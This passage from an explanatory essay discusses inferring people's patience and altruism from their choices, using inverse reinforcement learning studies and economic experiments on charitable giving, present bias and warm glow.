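Impatience can sometimes make a person's rewards easier to infer. Suppose an observer knows the costs in the gym example but not whether the benefit is 25 or 40 (own example). Someone who doesn't discount joins and exercises in both cases, so the observer can't tell from her behaviour which benefit is correct. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 exercises only if the benefit is 40, because −16 + 25/2 is negative and −16 + 40/2 is positive. If the possible benefits were 10 and 25 instead, only the person who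 doesn't discount would behave differently in the two cases.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) looked for this effect in simulations. They gave simulated people various biases, including myopia and hyperbolic discounting, and had an observer who knew the bias infer their rewards. In 20 randomly generated decision problems, every bias but one made the inference more accurate than perfect rationality did, if the bias had the right strength and the observer had enough data.

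They found the same in a driving simulation with four candidate reward functions. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, all four led to much the same manoeuvre, and the observer gained only 0.004 units of information out of a possible ln 4, or 1.39. When the driver planned three steps ahead, a reward function that favoured speed strongly enough led the driver to leave the road to overtake, and the gain rose to 0.70.

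The benefit can disappear if the observer has the wrong behavioural model. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational could be worse than ignoring her behaviour and keeping the prior. A rough model of the bias often did much better. Knowing the type of bias helped even without knowing its exact strength, and an observer who mistook one form of myopia for another still did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality.

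All of these people were simulated, since nobody can look up a real person's true reward function to check the answer. The hyperbolic rule in the simulations differs from the one in the gym example. It calculates values backwards one step at a time, and a single reward of size r that is t steps away counts as r/(1+krt). At each step, the agent generally uses the valuation it will hold at the next step, so the reversals that separate naive from sophisticated agents do not arise.

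Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how fast the error in the inferred reward grows with the error in the behavioural model. In the worst case, when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small mismatch can push the squared error above half its largest possible value. But their proof relies on distorting the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer recorded, which seems unlikely to happen by accident.

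Under a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity, the expected error is at most proportional to the mismatch. In simulations of false beliefs and of myopia, smaller mismatches went with smaller errors. The same held in a lunar-landing game, where the true behaviour came from a program trained to imitate ten human players.

This is encouraging, but less so for long-run values. For a person whose discount factor is γ₁ when the observer assumes γ₂, Hong and colleagues prove that

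mismatch ≤ 2nR |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where n is the number of actions and R is the largest possible reward. Take n = 2 and R = 1. Confusing 0.45 with 0.50 gives a limit of 0.73, while confusing 0.90 with 0.95 gives a limit of 40. The guarantee is weakest for patient people, whose distant concerns matter most to their choices.

Sophisticated agents can also violate the smoothness condition. In the gym example, the probability that such an agent joins jumps from 27 to 84 percent as the benefit passes 32, the point at which she starts to expect to exercise.

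Hong and colleagues also assume that an observer who knew the behavioural model perfectly could identify the reward. Each of their experiments had a single unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. Hanna's observer has the right model and still can't tell her from Rosa, so a better account of human biases would not help in that case.

### A gift or a lock

Confusing impatience with a lack of altruism matters much less over a century if the observer knows that a person's discounting is hyperbolic rather than exponential. Petra was indifferent between 10 units for herself now and 40 for other people in 20 years. If she discounts hyperbolically, λ/(1+20k) = 0.25, which allows λ = 0.25 with k = 0, λ = 0.5 with k = 0.05, or λ = 1 with k = 0.15. To give up the same 10 units for a benefit in 100 years, she would need other people to receive 40, 120 or 160 units, respectively. Under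 exponential discounting, the same three values of λ gave 40, 640 and 10,240.

Preference reversals cause a different confusion, because people who expect to change their minds may restrict their own future choices. Suppose Tomas puts money into an account in his daughter's name that nobody can touch for ten years. This looks like a gift, but if he will have to pay for her studies anyway, each unit in the account saves him a unit later. Suppose also that next year he will be tempted by a holiday worth 0.8 per unit spent.

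Let b = 0.5, γ = 1 and λ = 0. Today he values the saved fees at 0.5 and the holiday at 0.4, so he wants to save. Next year the holiday will be immediate and worth 0.8 to him, against 0.5 for the fees. If he is sophisticated, he locks the money away now, without caring about his daughter at all. (If present bias is itself a form of altruism between selves, he is making a gift to his own later self.)

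The account could also be the gift it appears to be. Let b = 1 and λ = 0.6, and suppose that the money is extra for Tomas's daughter and that each unit does her twice as much good as it would do him. Giving her a unit is then worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to him, and keeping it is worth 1. He doesn't need the lock, but it does him no harm.

The most direct test is to offer Tomas an account with the same lock that pays out to him instead, with a 2 percent bonus. He accepts if he only wants self-control, because 0.51 is more than 0.50, and refuses if he is making a gift, because 1.02 is less than 1.2.

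A second offer would show whether he needs the lock. It leaves the money in his daughter's name and adds the same bonus, but lets him withdraw it at any time. The giver accepts and leaves the money alone. The man who wants self-control refuses, since he knows he would spend it on the holiday, which he values today at only 0.41. Tomas might also be both generous and present-biased, and the two offers together would reveal that as well:

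| Motive | b | λ | Same lock, paid to Tomas | No lock, still his daughter's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | 1 | 0.6 | Refuses | Accepts |
| Self-control | 0.5 | 0 | Accepts | Refuses |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.6 | Refuses | Refuses |

Abbring and colleagues suggest that a willingness to restrict one's own future choices may be a better guide to present bias than the exclusion restrictions they study. They knew of no one who had yet formally included this willingness in a method for estimating dynamic choice models.

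Tomas's response to either offer could mislead the observer. A generous Tomas could take the first offer for the bonus and hand the money over in ten years, so the observer would have to see where it ends up. He might refuse the second because he expects relatives to ask for the money, rather than because he distrusts himself. A naive Tomas with strong present bias would accept the second offer, sure that he would never touch the account. The observer couldn't tell him from the patient giver until his first withdrawal.

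## Can concern for others be separated from a person's own interests?

An observer could have told whether Tomas was making his daughter a gift if the account had paid out to him instead. Changing the other person involved can also distinguish altruism from enjoyment of helping. IRL researchers have recently extended this idea to groups of people who act together over many steps, where the observer has to infer each person's rewards and altruism weight (λ) at the same time.

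### Two cooks

In an invented example, Bruno and Clara each work beside a partner in a restaurant kitchen. Once a shift, they can either pass their partner a tomato or get on with their own chopping, which is worth 1 to each of them. The tomato lets the partner finish a soup, which is worth 2 to the partner. (Assume for now that the wait is too short for discounting to matter.)

Bruno likes passing things, so passing the tomato has a reward of 1.5 for him, and he doesn't care what happens to it afterwards. Clara gets no reward from passing itself, but she wants her partner to succeed. Her λ is 0.75, so the soup is worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 to her. With β = 1, both pass the tomato 62 percent of the time.

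Now each of them gets a new partner, to whom a soup is worth only 1. Bruno still passes 62 percent of the time, while Clara's rate falls to 44 percent. If p is a cook's own reward for passing and x is what the partner gains, the log odds of passing are

p + λx − 1

Clara's two rates imply that p + 2λ = 1.5 and p + λ = 0.75, so λ = 0.75 and p = 0. For Bruno, both sums equal 1.5, so λ = 0 and p = 1.5.

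The observer needs to know x for each partner. Otherwise, Clara's choices would fit a λ of 1.5 just as well if soups were worth half as much to both partners. The partners' own choices can help the observer estimate x, because someone who gains a lot from soups will work harder to make them.

### The altruism scale

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, turn this into a general model. Each of n agents has an intrinsic reward rᵢ, which depends on the state and on the agent's own action. What the agent maximises is an effective reward:

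Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ × (average of the other n − 1 agents' intrinsic rewards)

A negative λ means that the agent gains from other people's losses. If everyone has λ = −1, the effective rewards always add up to zero, as in chess. If everyone has λ = n − 1, they all want the highest total reward for the group. Because the formula averages other people's rewards, the same λ gives each person less weight in a larger group. With λ = 0.75, Clara gives a single partner a weight of 0.75 but gives each of three colleagues 0.25.

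Agents choose by a softmax, but each Q now averages over the others' likely actions. When all agents respond to one another this way, the group is in a quantal response equilibrium.

### What one group leaves open

From Clara's point of view, her partner is part of the environment, so the ambiguity that made Marta and Ines look alike applies to each cook too. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that even an observer who knows every λ can determine intrinsic rewards from one group only up to potential shaping. For instance, Bruno might enjoy passing the tomato, or he might enjoy seeing it on the other counter a moment later.

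Counting the unknowns suggests why more groups help. With two cooks, five actions and S states, the policies contain 8S free numbers, fewer than the 10S intrinsic rewards to be inferred. If three cooks take turns working in pairs, the policies of the three pairs contain 24S free numbers, more than the 15S intrinsic rewards and three values of λ combined.

The extra numbers help only if the partners behave differently enough, and the theory expresses this as a rank condition. Let T be the matrix of probabilities of moving between states when Clara takes action a beside her first partner, and T′ the matrix for the same action beside her second. A false reward function for Clara must amount to potential shaping in both kitchens, so there must be potentials Φ and Φ′ with

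Φ − γTΦ = Φ′ − γT′Φ′

for every action. Constant potentials always satisfy this. To check for others, place I − γT and I − γT′ side by side, where I is the identity matrix, and stack these pairs for all the actions. The result has two columns for each state. If its rank is 2S − 1, one less than the number of columns, only constants work. If the two partners behave identically, the condition fails, because any Φ then works with Φ′ = Φ. The new partner plays the same role as a second environment did for Marta's observer.

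If Clara were selfish, two suitable partners would be enough to determine her rewards up to a constant. Because she is altruistic, her partner's current gain adds the same amount to all her options, so the observer could mistake it for her own liking for the state. Observing the partners in a second group as well avoids this mistake by determining their rewards. This requires only three groups and one more agent than a group contains.

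Villin and Dimitrakakis's main result, Theorem 1, is that hiding λ from the observer adds no further ambiguity. If the observer sees each of n + 1 agents in two groups that satisfy the rank condition, it can recover every λ exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant.

### Why a wrong λ shows

In the proof, given in an appendix, Villin and Dimitrakakis suppose that the observer has the wrong λ for one agent and tries to compensate for the error elsewhere. Say the observer gives Clara a λ of 1.5 instead of 0.75.

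The observer cannot offset Clara's extra concern for her partner by changing V, the long-run values Clara assigns to states. The rank condition allows only the same change in every state, and the extra concern matters more in some states than in others.

Changing Clara's own rewards cannot cancel the extra concern with both partners. She would have to dislike the states in which her partner does well, just enough to offset that concern. Because the partners differ in what they want and do, a correction that works with one is wrong with the other.

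The remaining option is to halve the partners' rewards, which would cancel the doubled λ and leave Clara's predicted choices unchanged. But the observer also watches the partners, who would choose differently if they gained half as much from soups.

This last step requires β to be known and the same for everyone. A selfish partner with half the rewards and twice the β would behave exactly as before. λ compares a unit of Clara's reward with a unit of her partner's, and choices alone provide no common unit. The model gets one by assuming that people who choose more consistently have more at stake, but a real partner might just be more careful.

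The proof also has gaps. It rules out the three kinds of compensation one at a time, but its conclusion that no combination would work needs a further argument. It also assumes that the partners want something. If they were indifferent to everything, Clara would act the same whatever her λ, even where the rank condition held. These may be exceptional cases, but the theorem as stated doesn't exclude them.

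### Two methods of inference

The rank condition is hard to check in practice, especially when β is unknown or people's choices don't exactly follow a softmax. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore use Bayesian inference, which gives a range of plausible answers whether or not the data determine a single one. They start with a uniform prior on λ from −5 to 5, as well as priors on the rewards and β.

Their direct method works as follows:

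1. Propose an intrinsic reward function and a λ for every agent.
2. Draw a value of β from its prior and calculate the equilibrium for each observed group.
3. Work out how probable the recorded actions are under those equilibria.
4. Adjust the proposal in the direction that makes the record more probable, add some random noise, and repeat.

The noise makes the program move among plausible answers instead of settling on one. The second step is the slow part because it requires solving a whole game each time. It also requires the game to have only one equilibrium. Villin and Dimitrakakis state that it does, but not every game does. For example, two cooks who gain only by ending up at the same stove could settle on either of two stoves, if they choose consistently enough. Theorem 1 avoids this problem because it starts from the policies people actually follow.

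The other method, which they prefer, has two stages. It first ignores rewards and infers from the recorded actions which policies each group might be following. It then looks for rewards and values of λ under which those policies are close to equilibrium. For each agent, it computes the softmax response to the other agents' policies and measures how far the agent's own policy is from that response. The largest of these distances is the group's policy stability gap, Δ. Each candidate is weighted in proportion to its prior times exp(−cΔ), where c sets how close to equilibrium the observer expects people to be. No step requires solving for an equilibrium.

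Villin and Dimitrakakis's method relaxes Boltzmann rationality more than it abandons it, because the gap it uses measures distance from a softmax response, though they present the method as inference without a behavioural model. They admit it is unclear whether such gaps capture human irrationality, and we can't tell systematic mistakes from scattered ones by the size of a gap.

### Tests in random games

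The main test used randomly generated games with 512 states, five actions and three players. Four simulated agents played in all four possible groups of three. Each method received 200 records of 1,000 steps, either divided among the four groups or all from one. The table gives the average error in λ over ten runs, on a scale where 1 is the expected error of random guessing.

| Method | Four groups | One group |
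|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, policy stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Two-stage, best-response gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |

The best-response gap in the middle row measures how much an agent could gain by switching to its best policy. Villin and Dimitrakakis also adapted two existing methods to the altruism model. These methods could use only one group, and had errors of 0.855 and 3.313.

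The top row supports the theory, since the same amount of data gave a far smaller error when it came from several groups. The bottom row is harder to reconcile with the theory, which implies that data from one group leaves the rewards ambiguous. The direct method did nearly as well with one group as with four, and the difference of 0.019 is less than two standard errors if the runs were independent.

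The direct method probably worked with one group because it started with other information about the agents. It assumes that agents are in a softmax equilibrium, and the simulated agents were. Its priors also restricted all rewards to between 0 and 1, which ruled out many of the reward functions that the theory allows. When Villin and Dimitrakakis made the prior on rewards nearly uniform in a separate test, the estimates of intrinsic rewards became no better than guesses. So one group can be enough for an observer who already knows a good deal about what people want and how they choose.

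The direct method's success was also limited to these games. With four players it was less reliable, and its errors grew as the data increased, perhaps because the equilibria became harder to fit. The direct method took about 100 minutes per run in the main test, compared with six for the two-stage method.

If random guessing means picking any value between −5 and 5, an error of 0.024 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.6 in λ (own calculation). That is small on a scale from fierce hostility to extreme self-sacrifice, but it is more than half the distance between a selfish person and one who cares about others as much as herself.

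### An assistant in the kitchen

A second experiment tested whether the inferred rewards are good enough to act on. It used a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game about running a kitchen, with three simulated chefs, two of whom worked each shift. One chef got a reward for cooking, one for delivering soup, and one for both. All were selfish or slightly spiteful, with λ between −0.25 and 0. They could get in each other's way by blocking the pot.

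After inferring the chefs' rewards from 1,000 records, Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one chef with an AI partner. The partner kept that chef's inferred intrinsic reward, but they set its λ to new values from −8 to 8. They compared how well the remaining chef did with the performance of a chef whose AI partner knew the true rewards.

The two-stage method's error in the chef's results was 0.025 with data from all three pairs and 0.330 with data from only one. A program that copied the replaced chef had an error of 0.548. Although its data included no generous chef, the two-stage method could produce a generous partner because it had learned what each chef wanted separately from how little the others cared.

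More worryingly, raising the intended altruism in one of the older methods, which scored 0.450, didn't help the chef and sometimes made the chef do worse. The new λ multiplies the inferred reward of the other chef. If that inference is wrong, a higher λ makes the partner work harder for something the chef doesn't want.

The experiment did not recover the values of λ accurately enough to compare the chefs. The best error was 0.008, which on the same reading of random guessing means a typical miss of about 0.26, as wide as the range from which the true values came. Always guessing zero would have been more accurate. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the method can recover what people want than that it can measure small differences in how much they care about each other. The direct method was too slow to include, so nobody knows whether its success with a single group would have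 carried over.

### If the cooks were people

The experiments used only simulated agents that followed the softmax rule. The method was also given the discount factor γ, which was 0.9 for every agent. Help always arrives at least one step later in this model, so assuming the wrong γ distorts the inferred λ, as in Petra's case. With a delay of one step, an observer who assumed a γ of 0.8 would infer a λ 12.5 percent too high.

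The model also assumes that agents know each other's intrinsic rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this reasonable for people who are familiar with each other, but it is a problem when agents are strangers. If Clara didn't know that her new partner cared less about soup, she would keep passing tomatoes 62 percent of the time, and the observer would mistake her for Bruno.

Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that each person cares equally about everyone. Suppose Clara's first partner is a friend, for whom her λ is 0.75, and her second is a stranger, for whom it is 0.25. She passes the stranger a tomato 32 percent of the time. An observer who assumes a single λ would solve p + 2λ = 1.5 and p + λ = 0.25, and get λ = 1.25 and p = −1. Clara would then appear to dislike passing things and to care more about her partners than about herself. To avoid this error, the observer would have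 to vary how useful the tomato is to the same partner.

### Learning altruism from human players

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, applied IRL to the helpful behaviour of real people. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play another version of *Overcooked*. Each participant had a minute to make as many onion soups as possible. Another player, in the neighbouring kitchen, had to walk much further for onions and called for help when passing the hatch between the two kitchens. The participant could help by putting an onion on the hatch, but this left less time for their own soups. The other player was a computer program, but the participants didn't know this.

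In the first round, Latino participants passed an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants passed 0.14. The standard deviations within the groups, 0.28 and 0.21, were both larger than the difference between these averages. The groups also differed in gender. Women made up 78 percent of the White participants and 52 percent of the Latino ones, and Oliveira and colleagues name gender as another possible influence on sharing.

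They then inferred one reward function for each group from 2,958 occasions on which a participant picked up an onion, 476 of which ended at the hatch. The reward depended on features of the game, such as where the player stood and who had an onion. The weights were scaled so that having onions in one's own pot had a weight of 1. On that scale, the other player having an onion had a weight of 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group. Because each group has a single function, the results can't show whether everyone in a group shared a little or a few people shared a lot.

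Oliveira and colleagues tested whether the rewards would transfer by applying them to six rearranged kitchens. In all six, the weight on sharing, relative to cooking, was higher in the function learned from Latino players than in the other function. A more ambitious test replaced onions with money. At each step, a simulated agent could keep its savings or donate one unit to a poorer agent. The researchers changed "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource" by hand and reused the learned weights. The agent with the weights learned from Latino players donated more often.

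No people took part in these transfer tests. The two donating agents differed only in the weight they placed on the other's resources (0.27 or 0.08), so it is unsurprising that the agent with the higher weight gave more. The result shows that a learned reward function can be used in a new task, which a copied policy could not. It doesn't show whether the reward function predicts what the participants would do with money, which Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing.

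The design doesn't separate altruism from other motives either. A participant might pass an onion out of concern for the other player, because passing is pleasant, because the arrangement seems unfair, or because the other player asked. The other player always needed onions and always asked for them, so there was no equivalent of Clara's second partner. Sharing also required little sacrifice, because participants received a fixed payment and lost only game points when they gave up an onion.

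Two of the features could in principle distinguish a warm-glow giver from an altruist. A warm-glow giver should value an onion on the hatch, which is the immediate result of giving, while an altruist should value an onion in the other player's hands, which benefits that player. But the records that Oliveira and colleagues used for IRL ended when the participant put the onion down, so none of them showed the other player picking it up. It is therefore hard to say what the weight on the feature for an onion in the other player's hands measures, although they carried it over to the donation task as concern for the other agent.

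The later rounds provide evidence of a different motive. In the second round, participants switched to the disadvantaged kitchen, and the program helped a random half of them. When they returned to the first kitchen, those who had received help shared much more than before, while the others hardly changed. The increase could be reciprocity, or the participants might have learned what was normal in the game or how useful an onion was. The fixed λ in Villin and Dimitrakakis's model would not by itself predict any change.

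### Altruism or warm glow?

Economists face a similar problem with donations to charity. They usually approach it by changing what a gift achieves without changing the act of giving. Suppose Dora and Emil each have 100 units and are each the only donor to a small charity (own example). Dora is an altruist, so her reward is ln(what she keeps) + 0.25 ln(the charity's total income). Emil gives for the warm glow, so his reward is ln(what he keeps) + 0.25 ln(his own gift). Both give 20 units.

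The government now taxes each of them 10 units and passes the money to the charity. Dora cares only about the total, which she can restore to 20 by giving 10 less. Emil gets no glow from paying the tax, and he cuts his gift only because he is a little poorer. The table also includes a donor with both motives, each with a weight of 0.125.

| Motive | Gift before the tax | Gift after the tax | Charity's income after the tax |
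|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Both | 20 | 15 | 25 |
| Warm glow | 20 | 18 | 28 |

Economists call this fall in donations crowding out. Andreoni's model of warm glow predicts that it is complete for a pure altruist and partial for anyone who also enjoys giving. The size of the fall therefore indicates the mixture of motives, but only if donors know about the grant. An altruist who hadn't heard of it would behave like Emil. A charity might also ask for less after receiving a grant, so its donations could fall even if all its donors were like Emil.

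A laboratory experiment can avoid both problems by fixing the charity's income in advance. For every unit the participant gives, the experimenter contributes one unit less. Dora should then give nothing, Emil should still give 20, and the donor with both motives should give about 11. Any gift must come from something other than concern for the charity's income, though it might be a wish to save the experimenter money or a misunderstanding of the rules.

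The same change would improve the onion game. If the other player received an onion whenever the participant kept one, someone like Clara would go back to cooking, while someone like Bruno would carry on passing.

These tests would misclassify a donor whose warm glow depends on doing some good. Suppose Emil enjoys giving only when his gift makes a difference. He would stop giving when the charity's income was fixed, just as Dora would. To tell them apart, the experimenter could offer each a choice between giving 20 units themselves and giving them up so that a stranger can give the charity 25. Dora would choose the stranger's gift because the charity gets more, while Emil would rather give the 20 himself.

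## Can patience and altruism be recovered together?

Dora, Emil and the two cooks gave help that arrived almost at once, so the observer could ignore their patience. When help takes years to arrive, the observer has to infer λ and γ together. Villin and Dimitrakakis recover λ from several groups of agents, but only if the observer already knows γ. Abbring and Daljord narrow down γ for one person, but don't separate her own interests from her concern for others. An observer could in principle combine the two approaches. But experiments that vary the delay and the beneficiary raise a harder problem, because people may not have a single γ and a single λ to recover.

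### Equations and unknowns

Leave λ aside at first, and suppose an observer watches one person in two environments. She has the same reward function in both, and β is 1. The formula that expresses r through her choices and long-run values holds in each environment, and subtracting one version from the other removes r:

log π₁(a|s) − log π₂(a|s) = V₂(s) − V₁(s) + γ(E₁[V₁(s′)] − E₂[V₂(s′)])

The subscripts mark the environment, so V₁ contains her long-run values in environment 1, and E₁ averages over the next states there. This gives one equation for each pair of state and action, or |S||A| equations for |S| states and |A| actions. The 2|S| + 1 unknowns are γ and two values for each state. With two actions, there is always one equation too few. With three actions and two states, there are six equations in five unknowns, and each further state or action adds to the surplus. One of the unknowns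 is a constant that has no effect on choices, so the count is slightly more favourable than this. When there are more equations than unknowns, a wrong γ will usually fail to satisfy at least one of them.

An example of our own shows where the information about γ comes from. Each spring, Nils has a bicycle that either works or doesn't. If he looks after it, it will work next spring, and if he neglects it, it won't. He can also swap it at a depot. His rewards for looking after, neglecting and swapping a working bicycle are 1, 2 and 0. For a broken one, they are −1, 0 and 0. His γ is 0.8. He lives first in a town where 90 percent of the depot's bicycles will work next spring, then in one where only 10 percent will.

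A working bicycle is worth more to Nils in the second town, where it is harder to replace. Swapping leaves him with the same prospects whatever he hands in, so the change in how much more often he swaps broken bicycles than working ones measures this gain undiscounted. He swaps broken bicycles 3.82 times as often as working ones in the first town and 5.33 times as often in the second, a rise of 0.333 in logs. Looking after a bicycle gets him a working one next year, so the change in his odds of doing so reflects the same gain discounted by one year. For a working bicycle, the odds of care over neglect rise from 1.075 to 1.403, or by 0.266 in logs. Dividing 0.266 by 0.333 gives his discount factor, 0.80.

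The observer didn't need to know Nils's rewards, which can differ in any way between a working and a broken bicycle as long as they are the same in both towns. For Zurcher's buses, by contrast, the observer had to assume that running costs were the same at two different mileages.

This calculation does not identify λ. If Nils's sister also uses the bicycle and he cares about her, her benefit is part of the r that cancelled. The observer would still find that γ is 0.80, but would have to change the beneficiary, as the multi-group theorem does, to learn how much of r was concern for her. The equation count also leaves room for recovering patience and altruism together, because three cooks who take turns working in pairs provide enough surplus equations to cover three unknown discount factors as well.

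Having enough equations does not prove that the discount factor γ can be recovered, though. Two identical towns would supply just as many equations, but V₁ = V₂ satisfies them for every γ. The equations also multiply γ by unknown values, so several discount factors could fit, as they did when Abbring and Daljord used a single exclusion restriction.

Subtraction also removes r only if Nils's motives stay the same. Suppose people in the second town admire anyone who looks after a bicycle. This adds 0.05 to his reward for looking after one there, whether or not it works. The observer would then calculate a γ of 0.95 and could not detect the error from the surplus equations. A change in β has a similar effect. If Nils chose more carefully in the second town, the observer would think he had more at stake there.

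### Delaying a gift and its cost together

An experimenter can try to keep people's motives the same by changing only the dates of payment. The simplest such experiment delays the giver's loss and the recipient's gain equally. As with Petra, a single discount function predicts no change in generosity.

*Intertemporal Prosocial Choice* (Islam, 2022) collects 11 studies that tried this with real rewards, and their results conflict. In *Giving it now or later* (Kovářík, 2009), 204 participants in Spain played dictator games with delays of up to 22 days, and delay made them less generous. An earlier version (Kovářík, 2008) reports no effect over short delays and more selfish choices over long ones. Dreber, Fudenberg, Levine and Rand also found less giving when they delayed payments by 30 days for 1,417 Americans recruited online.

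Fundraisers have seen the opposite. Breman (2011), in *Give more tomorrow*, asked people who already gave monthly to a charity to increase their donations either immediately, in one month or in two months. Across two field experiments in Sweden, with 1,134 donors in total, donors agreed to larger increases when these started later. Breman (2006), in a paper on one such experiment, reported that the difference was 32 percent and that 96.6 percent of donors were still committed after a year.

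In *Time inconsistent charitable giving*, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021) object that Breman compared two delayed increases in giving, because even the "immediate" increase began at the end of the month. In their first experiment, people came to a laboratory twice, a week apart, and decided on the first visit whether to give $5 of their participation fee to the charity GiveDirectly. Of the 179 people whose gift would come out of their pay that day, 31 percent agreed, compared with 45 percent of the 173 whose gift would come out a week later.

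Other experiments found little or no change. Kölle and Lauer (2018) used a public goods game, in which people pay into a common fund that benefits the whole group. Delaying costs and benefits equally had no effect on contributions. Kölle and Wenner (2021), in *Is Generosity Time-Inconsistent?*, had people divide tedious work instead of money, and found no significant effect of delay on generosity.

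The table gives Islam's estimates for these six studies, in standard deviations. A positive number means that people were more generous when the consequences came later.

| Study | Participants | Delay in days | Effect of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreber, Fudenberg, Levine and Rand | 1,417 | 30 | −0.12 |
| Kovářík | 204 | 2 to 22 | −0.06 |
| Breman | 1,134 | 30 or 60 | 0.04 |
| Kölle and Lauer | 248 | 365 | 0.07 |
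| Kölle and Wenner, early sample | 104 | 7 | 0.17 |
| Andreoni and Serra-Garcia | 759 | 7 | 0.71 |

Only the top and bottom figures differ significantly from zero. The bottom figure covers three experiments. It looks high, since a rise from 31 to 45 percent is only about 0.3 standard deviations (own calculation). Kovářík's figure averages over all his delays, which may hide a fall at the longest ones.

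The length of the delay doesn't explain the differences between studies. Islam found that delay increased generosity more when participants expected further contact with the experimenter or each other, perhaps because the contact would remind them of their decision. To test this, two research assistants telephoned 201 students in California. Each student received $6 that day and $6 a week later, and could donate part of one of these payments. Half expected a second call. Delay raised the average gift from $1.89 to $2.56 among students who expected one call, and from $2.03 to $2.35 among those who expected two. Neither increase was statistically significant, and contrary to Islam's prediction, the increase was larger among students who expected only one call.

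Random choice could explain a small part of the increase in giving. Under a softmax, delaying both payoffs multiplies the log odds of giving by D(t), which pulls the rate towards 50 percent. If only a minority give, their share should therefore rise a little with delay, even if people have only one discount function. But going from 31 to 45 percent changes the log odds from −0.80 to −0.20, which would require a γ of about 0.25 a week (own calculation). Fitting an IRL model with a single γ and no other explanation for the change would imply that these donors hardly cared about anything a month away. Random choice also can't explain why dictators gave less after a delay, because most of them keep more than half, and noisier choices should bring them closer to an even split.

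### Credit for saying yes

The conflicting results have led to conflicting theories. Dreber and her co-authors explained their results with a model in which a person has a short-run self and a long-run self. The short-run self is tempted to give, and delay weakens that temptation. Other models treat selfishness as the temptation, and some evidence supports them too. Martinsson and Wollbrant found that people with more self-control gave more in a dictator game, though only in a version that made them likely to notice a conflict between temptation and their better judgment.

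Andreoni and Serra-Garcia propose an explanation that doesn't require temptation. A donor looks generous as soon as she says yes, even if she pays later. In a simplified version of their model, let the gift have a cost of 1 and bring her a reward of u when she pays. Let m be the reward from looking generous on the day she decides, and let a fraction d of that reward return on the later payment date. She gives immediately if u + m ≥ 1, and agrees to give later if

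u + m(1/γ + d) ≥ 1

Delay makes giving more attractive even if she is perfectly patient, because she can enjoy the credit twice. With γ = 1, m = 0.2 and d = 0.5, delay lowers the minimum u at which she gives from 0.8 to 0.7. If u were spread evenly between 0 and 1.2 in the population, 33 percent of people would give immediately and 42 percent would agree to give later (own example). An observer who ignored reputation would instead conclude that donors discount their own money more steeply than the charity's.

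Their second experiment let people partly lock in an early decision. The 163 participants decided twice whether to give the same $5 gift, once a week in advance and once on the day of payment. In the first week they also chose a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance that the early decision would count. About 23 percent agreed in advance but refused on the day, while 14 percent did the reverse. A person who expects temptation to spoil her good intentions should want the early decision to count, as Tomas did when he locked up his savings. But most of those who agreed and later refused had chosen 10 percent. That fits people who wanted credit for saying yes without much risk of having to pay. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia acknowledge that it would also fit people who failed to foresee their own temptation and slightly preferred flexibility.

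The third experiment varied what the 20 or so other people in the room were told about each person's decisions. Without announcements, the share of people who gave was 10 percentage points higher in advance than on the day. This gap grew by 12 points when the experimenters announced the early decisions, and by 20 points when they also announced how firmly each person had committed. Only the 20-point increase was significant at the 5 percent level. According to the model, announcing everything, including the final decisions, should have raised giving on the day, but it didn't.

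Sjåstad (2019), in *Short-sighted greed?*, also found that reputation matters, in this case by having participants focus on either the future or the present. Those who focused on the future shared 36 percent more than the others in a hypothetical dictator game, but only when their choice was public rather than private. Someone who saw only public choices could easily conclude that far-sighted people are more altruistic, when they may just be more aware that others will remember what they did.

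### Choosing for oneself and for others

To test whether people discount for others as they do for themselves, an experiment must do more than delay both payoffs together. Kölle and Wenner's 240 participants came to a laboratory in three consecutive weeks. Each task was to turn an eight-letter string into numbers, which took a little over half a minute. In the first week, participants divided tasks between the second and third weeks, and in the second week they made the same decisions again. The experimenters then picked one decision at random to carry out, so each choice could have real consequences.

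Participants were more present-biased when choosing for themselves than when choosing for another person. When they chose only for themselves, they assigned 4.9 percent more tasks to the earlier date if they decided in advance than if the work was about to start, which corresponds to a present-bias parameter b of about 0.91. When they chose only for another person, the difference was 1.2 percent and b was about 0.97, which is not significantly different from 1.

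That difference should make generosity change over time. If both people's work is a week away, the participant multiplies the weight she gives her own work by 0.91 and the weight she gives the other person's by 0.97, so the other person's relative weight is λ × 0.97/0.91, or 1.07λ. When the work is immediate, neither bias applies and the relative weight is λ. A participant should thus become about 6 percent less concerned for the other person when the day arrives (own calculation). Kölle and Wenner found no significant change, though the predicted effect is small and they may have missed it. But the estimates of b from choices that traded one person's work against the other's were also too similar to distinguish.

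A second result is stronger evidence against a stable discount function. People who were strongly present-biased when choosing only for themselves were not noticeably more present-biased than others when weighing their own work against someone else's. A person's patience with her own tasks therefore poorly predicted how she would treat time when another person was involved. Kölle and Wenner suggest that people pay less attention to dates when the options differ in kind. They cite an experiment in which time mattered less when people chose between apples now and oranges later than when they chose between apples now and apples later. The averages also obscure large differences between participants, some of whom became more generous when they decided in advance, while a similar number became less generous.

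### When delay changes how close people feel

Delaying only the recipient's benefit should reduce giving if the donor discounts that benefit, and should have no effect if she gives for the warm glow. But in Grolleau and Meunier's *When Later is Better*, laboratory participants gave more to a charity when they knew it would receive the money after a delay. A model with a fixed λ could explain this only with a γ above 1. Grolleau and Meunier's explanation is that donors felt closer to the cause when the donation would arrive later. If they are right, changing the delay also changed λ.

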